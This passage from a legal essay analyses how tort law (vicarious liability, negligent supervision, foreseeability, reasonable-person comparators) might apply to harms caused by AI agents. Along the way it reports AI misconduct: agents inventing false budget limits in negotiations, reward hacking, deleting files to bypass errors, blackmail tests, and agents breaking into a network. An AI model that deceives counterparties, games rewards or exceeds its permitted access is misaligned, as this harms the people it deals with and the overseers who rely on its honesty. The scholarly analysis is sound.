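Vicarious liability also requires a principal, the party for whom an agent acts, such as an employer. Lior rejects the idea of an AI agent without a principal. A Canadian tribunal rejected a version of that idea when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. For Lior, the principal is whoever can most affect the agent's actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in a system's life that will often be the developer, and as use spreads it will more often be the operator or owner. If several parties share control, Lior would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from any of them.

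*AI Agents are not ready* takes the opposite view and concludes that *respondeat superior* does not fit AI deployments. American agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Causation is hard to prove when so many parties are involved, and fear of liability cannot deter an AI agent.

Courts often divide a loss among several defendants, so the number of parties is not a fatal problem. But Lior's test is vague. In the heating example, one company may have trained the model, another may have built the heating product, and the manager wrote the instruction to save energy. Each could have prevented the flood in a different way, and it is hard to say which had the most control. Under joint liability, the shopkeeper could recover the loss without settling that question, but the defendants would still have to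 argue over it when dividing the loss.

### Is an unspecified sub-goal part of the job?

Even if an AI agent can commit a tort and someone counts as its employer, the employer would escape vicarious liability if the harmful sub-goal were a frolic, meaning a departure from the employer's business for the agent's own purposes. Lior thinks this is impossible because AI agents, even misaligned ones, exist only to carry out purposes that humans coded into them and so have "no frolics to engage in".

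Reward hacking shows that this is a poor description of current systems. Arbel and colleagues say that an agent's goals emerge from its training data, rewards, instructions and surroundings, and match neither the user's goals nor the developer's. If so, an agent could depart from its employer's purposes altogether.

When a person uses AI purely as a tool, Yao would apply the ordinary product liability rules on defects and warnings. When a person and an AI system plan together, Yao would borrow from the rules on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. When the system drifts away from the task by itself, Yao would apply strict product liability and the rules on frolic and detour. A court would read the interaction log to find where the system left the authorised task.

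Most unspecified sub-goals would probably be within the scope of the job, because they are means of doing it. A driver who speeds to finish a delivery round is still working for the employer, even if the employer has banned speeding. The same is true of the heating agent, which switched off the cable to save energy, and of the agent that agreed to the Davos sponsorship. Gervais and Nay would define the scope by the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer or deployer gives an agent. If the prompt were broad, everything the agent did to carry it out would be within scope.

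Two experiments by Gervais and Nay show that agents can find new means without changing the goal. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and file errors. Across 50 trials it tried many different methods, and sometimes gave up, but never changed its objective. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. Nobody had told them to lie, yet they invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms. A human negotiator's employer would generally be liable for such lies. The experiments are weaker evidence about frolics, because each agent had a clear task and little occasion to do anything else.

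Goals that replace the task are harder to classify, and the classification may depend on whether the system is the user's agent or the company's. A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm has left its user's task, but the company that runs it set it up to hold long emotional conversations. From the company's point of view, the chatbot was doing its job very badly rather than departing from it.

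If the sub-goal is within scope, the deployer pays for the agent's carelessness without proof that the deployer was at fault, and may try to recover some of the money from the developer. An individual user might be in the same position if the court treats the user as a principal. If the sub-goal is a frolic, the injured person must prove that the deployer or user was personally negligent, or bring a negligence or product liability claim against the developer. Courts have a good reason to define frolics narrowly, if they use the concept for AI at all, because the injured person can't sue an AI agent as they could a human employee.

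### Careless selection, training and supervision

A principal can also be negligent in its own right, for example by carelessly selecting or supervising an agent. In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a negligent hiring claim against the owner and operator of an apartment complex. They had hired a caretaker without properly checking his criminal record and given him a passkey, which he used to enter a tenant's home and rape her. The crime was not part of his job, but they had been careless in giving him the key.

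This kind of claim suits AI agents because a court need not decide whether the software committed a tort or acted outside the scope of its work. O'Keefe and colleagues compare a lawless AI agent to an employee with known dangerous tendencies whose employer places them where they could foreseeably injure others. For example, a deployer might be negligent if it gave an agent access to its only copy of customers' files after test reports had shown that the agent sometimes deletes files to get past an error. The developer might also be negligent if its training rewarded that behaviour and it did not check for it. A user who saw the agent deleting files and let it continue might be negligent too.

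Gervais and Nay think a deployer may be reckless, rather than merely negligent, if it knows that an agent pursues its objective in ways that are hard to control and releases it in a field such as healthcare without adequate safeguards. They think a deployer may also be reckless if it avoids learning about the danger by refusing to run available tests. English law may be more lenient toward developers further from the harm. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce thinks makers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms.

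The weakness of direct negligence is that the people behind an AI system are not liable for the harm it causes if they were careful. Arbel and colleagues compare AI agents to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Sometimes the company could have prevented it with better screening or supervision, but often it could not have known, and watching every employee constantly is impractical. Watching an agent constantly would also cancel much of the benefit of using one. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must be able to impose consequences on the agents themselves, as it does on employees.

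### Which agent acted?

A court may have to work out which agent did the harm before it can judge either that agent or the people behind it. In Arbel and colleagues' example of the home internet connection, Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a group of small open-source agents. By the time the FBI calls, the small agents no longer exist. A log shows that something calling itself a particular build of Claude approved one of the connections, but nobody admits running it.

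Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts an AI's many copies and helpers into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties fall on the unit that caused the harm. They illustrate thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty.

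One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and every action in its name would need a secure digital certificate. The owners would be traceable, and the A-corp would have its own money to pay damages. The AI systems running it would have reason to avoid torts, because damages would use up resources they need for their goals.

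Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argued that AI agents' limits and constant need for human consultation weakened the case for treating them as "e-persons". Arbel and colleagues reply that this argument already feels dated, and agents have since become able to work alone for much longer.

Much of negligence law still doesn't require thick identification. If the court is judging the householder's decision to accept the offer, or a developer's failure to stop its agents from entering default passwords, it only has to connect the agents to those people. If it is judging the act itself, it needs more, because the result can depend on whether it treats the agents as one actor or several. One agent may have wrongly reported that a network was open to the public, and another may have reasonably relied on the report. The second agent did nothing careless when judged alone, but the group,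 judged as one actor, broke into a defence contractor's network without checking.

### How careful can a user be?

Users have their own duty of care. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) is mainly about systems that recommend a decision to a person, such as a tool that helps a doctor choose a treatment. Buying the tool does not end the doctor's duty to the patient. Selbst warns that if all liability moved to manufacturers, professionals could disclaim their duties "by buying a fancier computer".

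But Selbst also thinks AI may make the duty impossible to enforce. A user breaches a duty of care only if more care would have prevented the harm. More care can prevent harm when a system copies a human ability, such as recognising a pedestrian, because a person can see when it is wrong. But many AI systems are useful because they find patterns people cannot see. A doctor may then be unable to tell a brilliant recommendation from a bad one, however careful they are. AI might reduce the number of injuries while leaving the remaining victims with nobody to sue for negligence.

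Selbst identifies three further difficulties. People react too slowly and lose concentration when they supervise machines. AI adds security weaknesses to decisions that did not previously involve software. Its errors may also fall more heavily on some groups than others, and negligence law imposes no general duty to prevent this. Courts normally learn what careful use of a new technology looks like, but Selbst doubts that they will learn quickly enough, because companies keep their systems secret and change them fast, and much depends on context. Selbst therefore suggests that legislation should at least require AI systems to be transparent and interpretable.

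The argument is strongest for recommendations that nobody can check, but a medical tool can also make obvious mistakes. Selbst cites a report that IBM's Watson suggested giving a cancer patient with severe bleeding a drug that could make the bleeding worse, a mistake that a competent doctor should catch.

Many AI agents do ordinary human work, such as booking travel or deleting files, so a person who saw the harmful step would often recognise it as a mistake. But the agent may finish before the user looks, and a user who has to approve hundreds of steps will stop reading them carefully. The user's best chance to prevent harm often comes earlier, when they decide what the agent may do unsupervised.

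A user's carelessness also matters when the user suffers the loss. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the taskforce added contributory negligence to its final statement. Under that rule, an English court can reduce a claimant's damages to reflect the claimant's share of responsibility. If the heating agent had flooded the manager's own building and the manager had sued the product's maker, the court could have reduced the award because the manager had given the agent an out-of-date plan.

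## Is a harm foreseeable when the route to it was not?

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) asks how American courts should treat injuries that nobody predicted. In the paper's example, an AI agent controls the thermostat, kitchen appliances and electric stove in someone's home. One night, while the resident is asleep, it turns on the stove. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation.

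Abungu does not say why the agent turned on the stove. Suppose the resident had asked for a warm kitchen by morning, the thermostat had lost its connection, and the agent chose to use the stove for heat instead. The developer's staff had never thought of an agent heating a room that way, but they all knew that unattended stoves start fires.

### Where foreseeability comes in

A lack of foreseeability can defeat an American negligence claim at three points: duty, breach and proximate cause.

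The judge decides whether there was a duty, often before a jury hears anything. In states that consider foreseeability at this stage, the judge asks whether the developer could have foreseen harm to someone like the resident. In the famous case of *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have predicted harm to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe everyone a duty of care, and that the jury should consider foreseeability later, under proximate cause.

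This question divides the states over section 7 of the Restatement. Abungu lists Arizona and Wisconsin among the states that, like Iowa, have removed foreseeability from the duty element, but most states have kept it. A 2011 survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, which Abungu relies on, found that most courts look closely at the particular injury or risk, and that only a handful consistently ask whether the defendant created some general kind of risk.

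To decide breach, the jury asks whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have seen a risk likely or serious enough to call for more care. The jury does not have to find that anyone could have predicted the actual injury. Cardi imagines two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent, because both exposed other people to the same dangers.

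To decide proximate cause, the jury compares the actual injury with the risk the defendant should have foreseen. A Connecticut court asked whether the harm was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail on proximate cause because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unexpected.

An odd chain of events is therefore most obviously a problem for establishing proximate cause, but courts often find proximate cause despite one. Abungu cites two cases on unexpected chains and victims, and the court held the injury foreseeable in both. In one, a railway collision sent an engine speeding out of control around a circular track until it injured a passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

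British courts are often generous to claimants who have suffered physical injury. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, and a boy suffered severe burns. The House of Lords held that it was enough for burns to be foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

### How the description decides the case

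The stove developer's lawyers would ask whether anyone could have foreseen that an agent cut off from a thermostat would use a stove as a heater, at night, with something flammable beside it. The resident's lawyers would ask whether anyone could have foreseen that an agent with control of a stove might start a fire. Both descriptions of the accident are accurate, but the narrower one makes the harm look less foreseeable, as with the Davos sponsorship.

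No rule of logic determines which description a court should use, so the court's choice often decides the case. According to Abungu, New York courts examine the particular circumstances at the duty stage. A judge there could accept the developer's description and dismiss the claim before a jury considered whether the developer had been careful.

Herbosch thinks the law already favours the resident's description. Negligence requires that the category of harm be foreseeable, not the precise harm that occurred. Everyone knows that AI systems make errors, and their likely effects follow from what the system does. For example, a self-driving car may crash, and a diagnostic tool may give a wrong diagnosis.

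Herbosch's argument relied on the fact that systems in 2025 each did a specific task. Herbosch warned that more autonomous systems might make even the category of harm unpredictable. Agents now do many kinds of work, so it is harder to predict the dangers from an agent's purpose. But knowing what the agent can access still helps to predict them. For example, an agent that can turn on a stove can start a fire, whatever its user asked it to do.

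The law professor Gabriel Weil reaches a similar result at a different stage. According to Abungu, Weil wants courts to interpret foreseeability broadly at proximate cause, so that a developer is liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if nobody could have anticipated the specific harm. Weil would also go beyond negligence to strict liability, and *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite. Herbosch's and Weil's arguments would both help the resident before a jury, but Abungu is concerned that in some states the case may never reach one.

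### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu also tries to explain why the developer, rather than the victim, should bear the risk of surprises, using the idea of "abstraction choices", borrowed from Selbst and two co-authors. For example, engineers who design a coffee machine treat it as a device that turns water and beans into coffee. They do not consider where the water comes from or who grew the beans. By leaving these things out, they also make a claim about what they are responsible for.

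AI developers also draw boundaries when they define a problem mathematically and let training find whatever method gets the best results. They choose large neural networks over decision trees or written rules, which people can read, because the networks perform better. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model find its own way to earn it. Abungu concludes that AI agents are opaque and autonomous because developers chose performance over predictability, and that developers should not escape liability by pointing to that opacity and autonomy.

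This conclusion conflicts with a well-known argument that the philosopher Andreas Matthias made in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises it, manufacturers cannot foresee what a learning machine will do and lack control over it, so it is hard to hold them responsible. On this view, society must either ban such machines or accept a "responsibility gap". Abungu answers that manufacturers gave up that control on purpose.

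Abungu finds some support in cases where courts have shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's conduct made the truth hard to establish. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that the missing lifeguard had not caused the deaths. The analogy is imperfect because the hotel had broken a safety law, whereas building a neural network is not wrongful in itself. *Haft* also concerned proof of causation, not foreseeability.

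Abungu's proposed reform is narrower than the argument behind it. At the duty stage, courts would treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) of a developer's autonomous agent. The injured person would not have to trace the harm to a particular design decision. The reform would change the law most in New York and not at all in Oregon, where courts effectively presume a duty already. Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but let judges set it aside for policy reasons. Abungu would reserve that power for extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security.

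The reform would leave breach and proximate cause unchanged. The stove's developer could still argue to the jury that it had designed and tested the agent carefully, or that this fire was not a foreseeable result of anything it did. The reform would give the resident a hearing but not guarantee a win. A hearing could still make a large difference. Kentucky's courts moved to a more general test of duty in 2013 largely because judges had been ending too many cases early in defendants' favour.

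There is some reason to doubt Abungu's view that juries will treat both sides fairly. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people rate an outcome as more foreseeable when the victim is vulnerable, such as a child. Jurors also know the outcome when they judge the case. Courts tell them to consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but an outcome such as a fire is hard to disregard.

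The reform is also limited to personal injury, so it leaves out most of the harm that AI agents have done so far. It would not apply if the fire had destroyed the kitchen but hurt nobody. It would not help someone whose files an agent deleted, or Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent committed him to a sponsorship he could not afford.

### Does a broad category make everything foreseeable?

At the duty stage, almost any injury caused by an AI agent would be foreseeable, because it is hard to think of one that would not count as misuse, malfunction or misalignment. Developers of autonomous agents would therefore almost always owe a duty to avoid injuring people. Drivers already owe a similarly broad duty to other road users, and judges don't usually ask whether a driver could have foreseen a particular crash before letting a jury consider it.

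The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty altogether. They think making people responsible for preventing injuries they could not foresee is unreasonably burdensome, and pointless because nobody takes precautions against the unforeseeable. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still limit liability at the later stages, and that a broader duty might encourage developers to build more transparent systems.

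At those later stages, a very broad description such as "AI agents sometimes injure people" does not help the resident much. It does not identify a precaution or give a jury a probability to weigh against the precaution's cost. The resident has to say what the developer should have done, such as adding ordinary software that keeps the stove off until a person confirms the request. That check guards against unattended fires, whatever the agent's reason for turning the stove on.

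The precaution also suggests how broadly to describe the harm. Under section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. If the developer was careless because it let an agent turn on a stove unattended, the relevant risk is an unattended fire. The lost connection and the agent's odd idea about heating are details of how the fire came about, and the check would have prevented it even if no one had predicted those details.

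This approach still excludes some harms. Suppose nothing caught fire, but a worried neighbour saw the stove's warning light, crossed the street and slipped on ice. The developer's carelessness contributed to the fall, but the risk of a fall on ice was not what made it careless to leave out the check.

The approach is less helpful if the resident can't identify a missing safeguard and argues only that the developer should have tested more. The resident then has to show what kind of danger the tests would probably have revealed, and that the developer would have acted on it. Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts often relax this requirement when there is strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent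 because it made that kind of accident more likely.

### What if nothing predictable can do the job?

The claim that unpredictability is a choice is most convincing when a more predictable design was available. Abungu suggests decision trees, rule-based systems, shallow neural networks and simpler models that use attention, a technique central to modern language models. But decision trees and rule-based systems cannot take an open-ended request in plain English and work out how to run a household. Abungu acknowledges that simpler models are often less accurate, and that the choices that make agents opaque "are the reason the technology functions as it does". If there is no predictable alternative, the developer could only choose whether to build an agent at all.

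Abungu answers two related objections. The first is that unpredictability is intrinsic to these systems, and Abungu replies that developers could reduce it significantly if they thought less narrowly about the technical problem. The second is that companies spend heavily on interpretability (research into how models work inside), and Abungu replies that they treat it as secondary to performance. Both replies may be right, but neither shows that a developer could have built a predictable agent that did the same job.

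Herbosch argues that explainability generally makes a system the more reasonable choice, because people will catch more of an explainable system's errors with the same amount of supervision. But Herbosch does not treat explainability as an absolute requirement, because complex models may offer benefits that simpler ones cannot.

A better reply to the objection is that an opaque model does not have to control everything. With ordinary software between the model and the stove, the developer can predict what the stove will do even if the model's requests are unpredictable. The important choice in this case was to connect the model to a dangerous appliance without that software, and that choice had little to do with neural networks.

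But the model's developer may not have made that choice. A smart-home company might have licensed a general-purpose model and connected it to the stove itself. Abungu's rule is aimed at developers and does not cover how to divide responsibility between the two companies. It would be odd to hold the developer responsible for the harm because it chose a neural network, when another company chose to let that network operate a stove.

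The developer's decision to release the agent can also be negligent. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can deal with behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. If a substantial danger remains after every available precaution, releasing the product may itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also quotes Lord Reid, who wrote in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

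Ramakrishnan expects the defence of unpredictability to go badly in front of a jury. A developer that said it had released a dangerous model because it could not reduce the danger would invite punitive damages, which courts award to punish outrageous conduct. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour, argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. There have been few such cases, so this is weak evidence of how courts would respond.

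Releasing an agent is not negligent merely because some risk remains. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground lost her case because the chance of such an accident was so small. A developer might likewise be entitled to release an agent that occasionally does something inexplicable, if serious accidents are rare enough and the benefits large enough.

### What should a reasonable developer anticipate?

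Because juries consider what the defendant should have known at the time, a harm can become foreseeable as evidence accumulates. The experiments on cheating, Anthropic's blackmail tests and the attack on Scott Shambaugh all add to what a developer should know. System cards, in which developers describe how a model behaved in testing before its release, add to it too. Any warnings before the breach of Hugging Face matter for the same reason.

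Legislation also names some of these dangers. As Ramakrishnan notes, statutes in California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols against certain kinds of autonomous behaviour. California's statute covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A company subject to that statute would find it hard to argue that it had never considered that a model might break into a computer.

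A known possibility may still be improbable, and an experiment designed to provoke bad behaviour does not show how often it happens in ordinary use. One such result might justify requiring an easy precaution, such as the check on the stove, or further tests under realistic conditions, but it would rarely justify requiring a company to withdraw a useful product.

Developers, deployers and users also know different things. Rane argues that ordinary people are bad at predicting AI systems because they expect the systems to behave like humans. In one experiment, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop, and Claude stocked tungsten cubes, which a human shopkeeper would not put in a vending machine. Developers are much better placed to find such tendencies by testing, but Rane thinks they have too little incentive to do so. Rane calls this the foreseeability paradox. The resident who went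 to bed with the agent running may therefore have had no reason to worry about the stove, even if the developer did.

### Does this penalise disclosure?

If evidence of danger makes a harm foreseeable, a company may prefer not to look for it. Test results can help a plaintiff prove that a product causes harm and that its maker knew, which may expose the company to punitive damages as well as compensation. Manufacturers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test their products or report problems. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face less pressure to do so, even though society depends on them to discover risks that few outsiders can study.

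The objective standard reduces the incentive to stay ignorant of risks, because skipping tests that a careful developer would have run is itself evidence of negligence. It also reduces the incentive to choose a riskier way of releasing a model in order to leave less evidence. Ramakrishnan gives the example of publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it privately. Victims of a cyberattack would then find it harder to prove which model the attacker had used, but a jury could also find that the developer was negligent to release the weights without a good reason.

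Once one developer publishes a report that its agents misuse household appliances, its competitors should know about the problem too, and so should a smart-home company that buys the model. Herbosch considers clear warnings to deployers part of the developer's duty. A developer that gives such a warning may more easily show that it took care, and a deployer that ignores the warning may have to bear some of the loss.

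These effects are weakest for dangers that nobody else has discovered and that a reasonable developer might not have known to look for. By investigating such a danger, a company creates evidence against itself when it might otherwise have had nothing to explain. These are also the dangers that other developers most need to hear about.

Rane would have courts reward disclosure. Courts would start by presuming that AI behaves less predictably than humans and that people should not use it for decisions with a significant chance of harming someone. Developers could rebut these presumptions by publishing full analyses of a model's behavior and by having independent testers examine it in realistic uses, with data and code that others could check. This would work only if publishing the findings helped a developer in court more than knowing about the danger hurt it.

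Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead make a developer that negligently injured someone pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough, because any form of liability makes evidence of harm costly to the company that finds it. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, and give independent inspectors the power to check that they have.

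## Can an AI system be compared with a reasonable person or with other machines?

A jury compares a motorist with a reasonable driver on the same road. If a computer was driving, the benchmark, or comparator, could be that same reasonable driver, another computer, or everyone on the road as a group. The choice can change the result, because a reaction time that is excellent by human standards may be poor for a machine, and a system that rarely has accidents may still cause a crash that any attentive person would have avoided.

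### Judging the machine's act by a human standard

A pedestrian hit by a human taxi driver has to prove that the driver was careless, but one hit by a self-driving taxi can sue the supplier under product liability, which *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) treats as strict, meaning that no proof of carelessness is needed. Abbott argues that this discourages companies from replacing people with machines, even when the machines would have fewer accidents. He therefore proposes that a supplier be liable only in negligence if it can prove that its system is safer on average than a person. The court would judge what the computer did, regardless of how well it was designed, and the supplier would still pay the damages because a computer owns no property.

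Under this proposal, a good average safety record only moves the supplier from strict liability to negligence, and plaintiffs can challenge that average. If a carmaker predicted one death per 200 million miles but its cars caused one per 50 million, strict liability would return. Even if the average is accurate, the court still has to ask whether a reasonable person would have done what the system did. If a car is ten times safer than people overall but only half as safe in the rain, Abbott thinks the manufacturer would probably still be liable for accidents in the rain. The same would apply if a program that reads medical scans better than doctors overall, but is weak at detecting lung cancer, missed a tumour that a physician should have seen.

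Abbott has in mind machines that choose their own means, such as a self-driving car that works out how to reach a passenger's destination. An AI agent that sets its own sub-goals also fits this description. Abbott also requires the machine to be doing something a person could reasonably do, so the software that drives a taxi qualifies but the engine does not.

The contrast with strict liability is less sharp than Abbott suggests, since much of product liability already depends on reasonableness. A victim who says that software was badly designed may have to show that the maker could have used a better design. Under Abbott's test, the victim would only have to show that a careful driver would have stopped or, in the case of the burst pipe, that a competent caretaker would have left the heating cable on. Some victims might therefore find negligence easier to prove than a design defect. In the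 later book chapter *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) gives this simplicity as an argument for the proposal.

The legal scholar Chagal-Feferkorn also objects to applying different tort rules to people and machines that do the same job. A physician or an algorithm may misdiagnose a patient, but the law has traditionally treated the algorithm as a mere tool. In *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021), Chagal-Feferkorn concludes that the reasonableness standard can generally work for algorithms that learn by themselves, and proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that accounts for differences in how algorithms and people make decisions.

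Some of those differences should make the standard stricter. Nobody blames a motorist for taking a second to react, but a computer that took a second might be badly made. A more lenient standard where machines are weak is harder to justify. Suppose a self-driving car misreads a police officer's hand signal that any human driver would understand. If the court excused the car because gestures are difficult for software to interpret, it would be accepting the defence that failed in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, where the defendant argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgment.

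### Reasonable behaviour as a research target

In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, a paper for computer scientists, Rane (2024) argues that researchers should make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal when they build and test models. A history of erratic behaviour does not excuse a person from the standard, and Rane thinks it should not excuse a model or the people responsible for it.

Researchers usually measure how many mistakes a model makes. Rane wants them to also study what kind of mistakes it makes, and whether a person could understand a mistake, work around it and limit the damage. A very capable model can behave unreasonably, just as a very intelligent person can. The reasonable person is also different from the average person, since the average driver may sometimes text at the wheel and doing so is still unreasonable.

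Rane doubts that anyone can reduce reasonable behaviour to a number in advance, and gives an example from criminal law. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a trial judge told jurors that proof beyond reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed, holding that the concept was inherently qualitative. A negligence standard based on accident rates would need the kind of number that the court rejected.

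Rane accepts that human behaviour is sometimes the wrong target. A program that plays Go or predicts protein shapes is useful because it finds solutions people would not, and it can do so without affecting anyone outside its task. Ideas of what is reasonable also differ between places. An American laboratory might train a system to spot poachers in footage from African national parks, and the system might mistake a farmer protecting livestock for a poacher. Where a model makes decisions about people's lives, Rane treats the human standard as a minimum.

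### Holding people to the machine's standard

Under Abbott's second proposal, once machines are safer than people and practical to use, courts would judge people by what a machine would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a motorist travelling at 40 miles an hour, and the car hits the child. A jury today might find that no reasonable driver could have stopped in time. Under Abbott's rule, the motorist would be liable if the family showed that the same model of car stops within about 100 feet when software is driving.

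Abbott defends this with Holmes's argument about the man born hasty and awkward. Everyone is like that man when compared with a good enough machine. People could still drive themselves, but they would have to pay for any harm that a machine would have avoided. The rule would not apply if no suitable machine existed, if there was an overriding reason to use a human, such as a regulation requiring one, or if the motorist could not get a machine or reasonably afford one. For example, nobody would have to buy a perfectly safe car that cost $1 million.

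Abbott rejects the simpler rule that a reasonable person lets the computer drive, because machines may be better overall but worse in some conditions. Suppose computers are ten times safer than human drivers in general but half as safe on ice, and a careful human driver skids on black ice. The simpler rule would make the driver liable just for having driven. Under Abbott's rule, the driver would not be liable if a computer would have skidded too.

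Eventually courts would judge machines by the machine standard as well, so that a jury could compare an Audi's stopping distance with a Volvo's. Abbott leaves open whether the benchmark should be the customary, the average or the safest technology, although every manufacturer but one could fail a benchmark set by the safest.

Abbott expects that courts will more easily establish what a computer would have done than what a reasonable person would have done, because computers are more predictable. That is plausible for stopping distances but much less so for AI agents built on language models. Vaid's experiments showed how much a single sentence in the instructions can change such agents' behaviour. If a court reran a task a hundred times to find out what a reasonable agent would have done, it might get several answers, and it would have to decide how many runs needed to go well.

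### One rate for humans and machines

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) criticizes both comparisons. Diamantis argues that the human standard is too low, since AI can and should outperform people at many tasks, and that there are often too few AI systems doing the same work to compare. Diamantis would therefore combine the two groups and consider a system negligent if it caused injury more often than the combined group of people and AI systems engaged in the same type of conduct.

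For driving, let m be the number of miles, r the number of injuries per mile, and H and A the human and AI drivers. The benchmark is

R = (m_H r_H + m_A r_A) / (m_H + m_A).

Suppose humans drive 900 million miles a year and cause 2 injuries per million miles, while AI systems drive 100 million miles and cause 1 per million. Together they cause 1,900 injuries in 1,000 million miles, or 1.9 per million. A system that causes 1.5 injuries per million miles passes because its rate is below the combined rate. If humans instead drive 100 million miles and AI systems 900 million, the total falls to 1,100 injuries and the combined rate to 1.1, so the same system fails. The combined rate falls because AI systems now do most of the driving, even though neither group's injury rate has changed.

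Diamantis sees this tightening as an advantage, because AI must meet a higher standard as algorithms improve and spread. Another advantage is that the benchmark works even when there are very few comparable algorithms. Diamantis also argues that companies would have an incentive to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those.

The last claim depends on which drivers a new system replaces. Suppose the combined rate is 1.1 injuries per million miles, and the system that causes 1.5 takes over 50 million miles from human drivers. It causes 75 injuries where they would have caused 100, so the roads become safer, but the company is liable because its system fails the test. If the combined rate is 1.9, the same system passes even if it makes the roads more dangerous by replacing AI drivers that cause only 1 injury per million miles.

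As human drivers disappear, the benchmark also moves toward the average for AI systems. Some systems must be worse than that average unless all are equally safe, so a company could be negligent for running an extremely safe car because its competitors' cars were slightly safer. Ordinary negligence law does not treat everyone who is below average as careless.

In Corporate Crime Reporter's June 2024 interview, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis said that a company would not be liable even if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided that the AI caused fewer accidents than the baseline. If it caused more, the company would be liable for the accidents it caused. For example, if the baseline were a combined rate of 1.9 injuries per million miles, a company whose system caused 1.8 would pay nothing, while one whose system caused 2 would pay for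 all the injuries it caused.

Because so much would depend on the threshold, luck could decide the outcome. A system with a true rate of 1.5 injuries per million miles should cause about 15 injuries in 10 million miles. But if injuries occur independently, it has roughly a one in eight chance of causing 20 or more, which would put it over the threshold. Measuring over more miles would be more reliable, but the first people injured would have to wait while those miles were driven.

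### The careful and competent driver

Regulators of self-driving vehicles have chosen a human comparator and set it above the average. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. This standard governs which vehicles may use the roads, not who pays after a crash, but it is an example of a public authority trying to make a phrase much like "reasonable care" testable.

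The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart had considered two other standards. One was that of a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the other was being safer overall than the average human driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, explains that the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or careless. A careful and competent driver is therefore better than average.

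Some people wanted a higher standard, since machines don't get tired and may see hazards sooner. In its draft, the department instead chose equivalence with careful and competent drivers, arguing that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard and that a stricter British rule would depart from international rules and delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. An earlier government had proposed much the same standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

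According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' trade body, the consultation closed on 9 September and the statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary correspondence, reports that the government expects to finish the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

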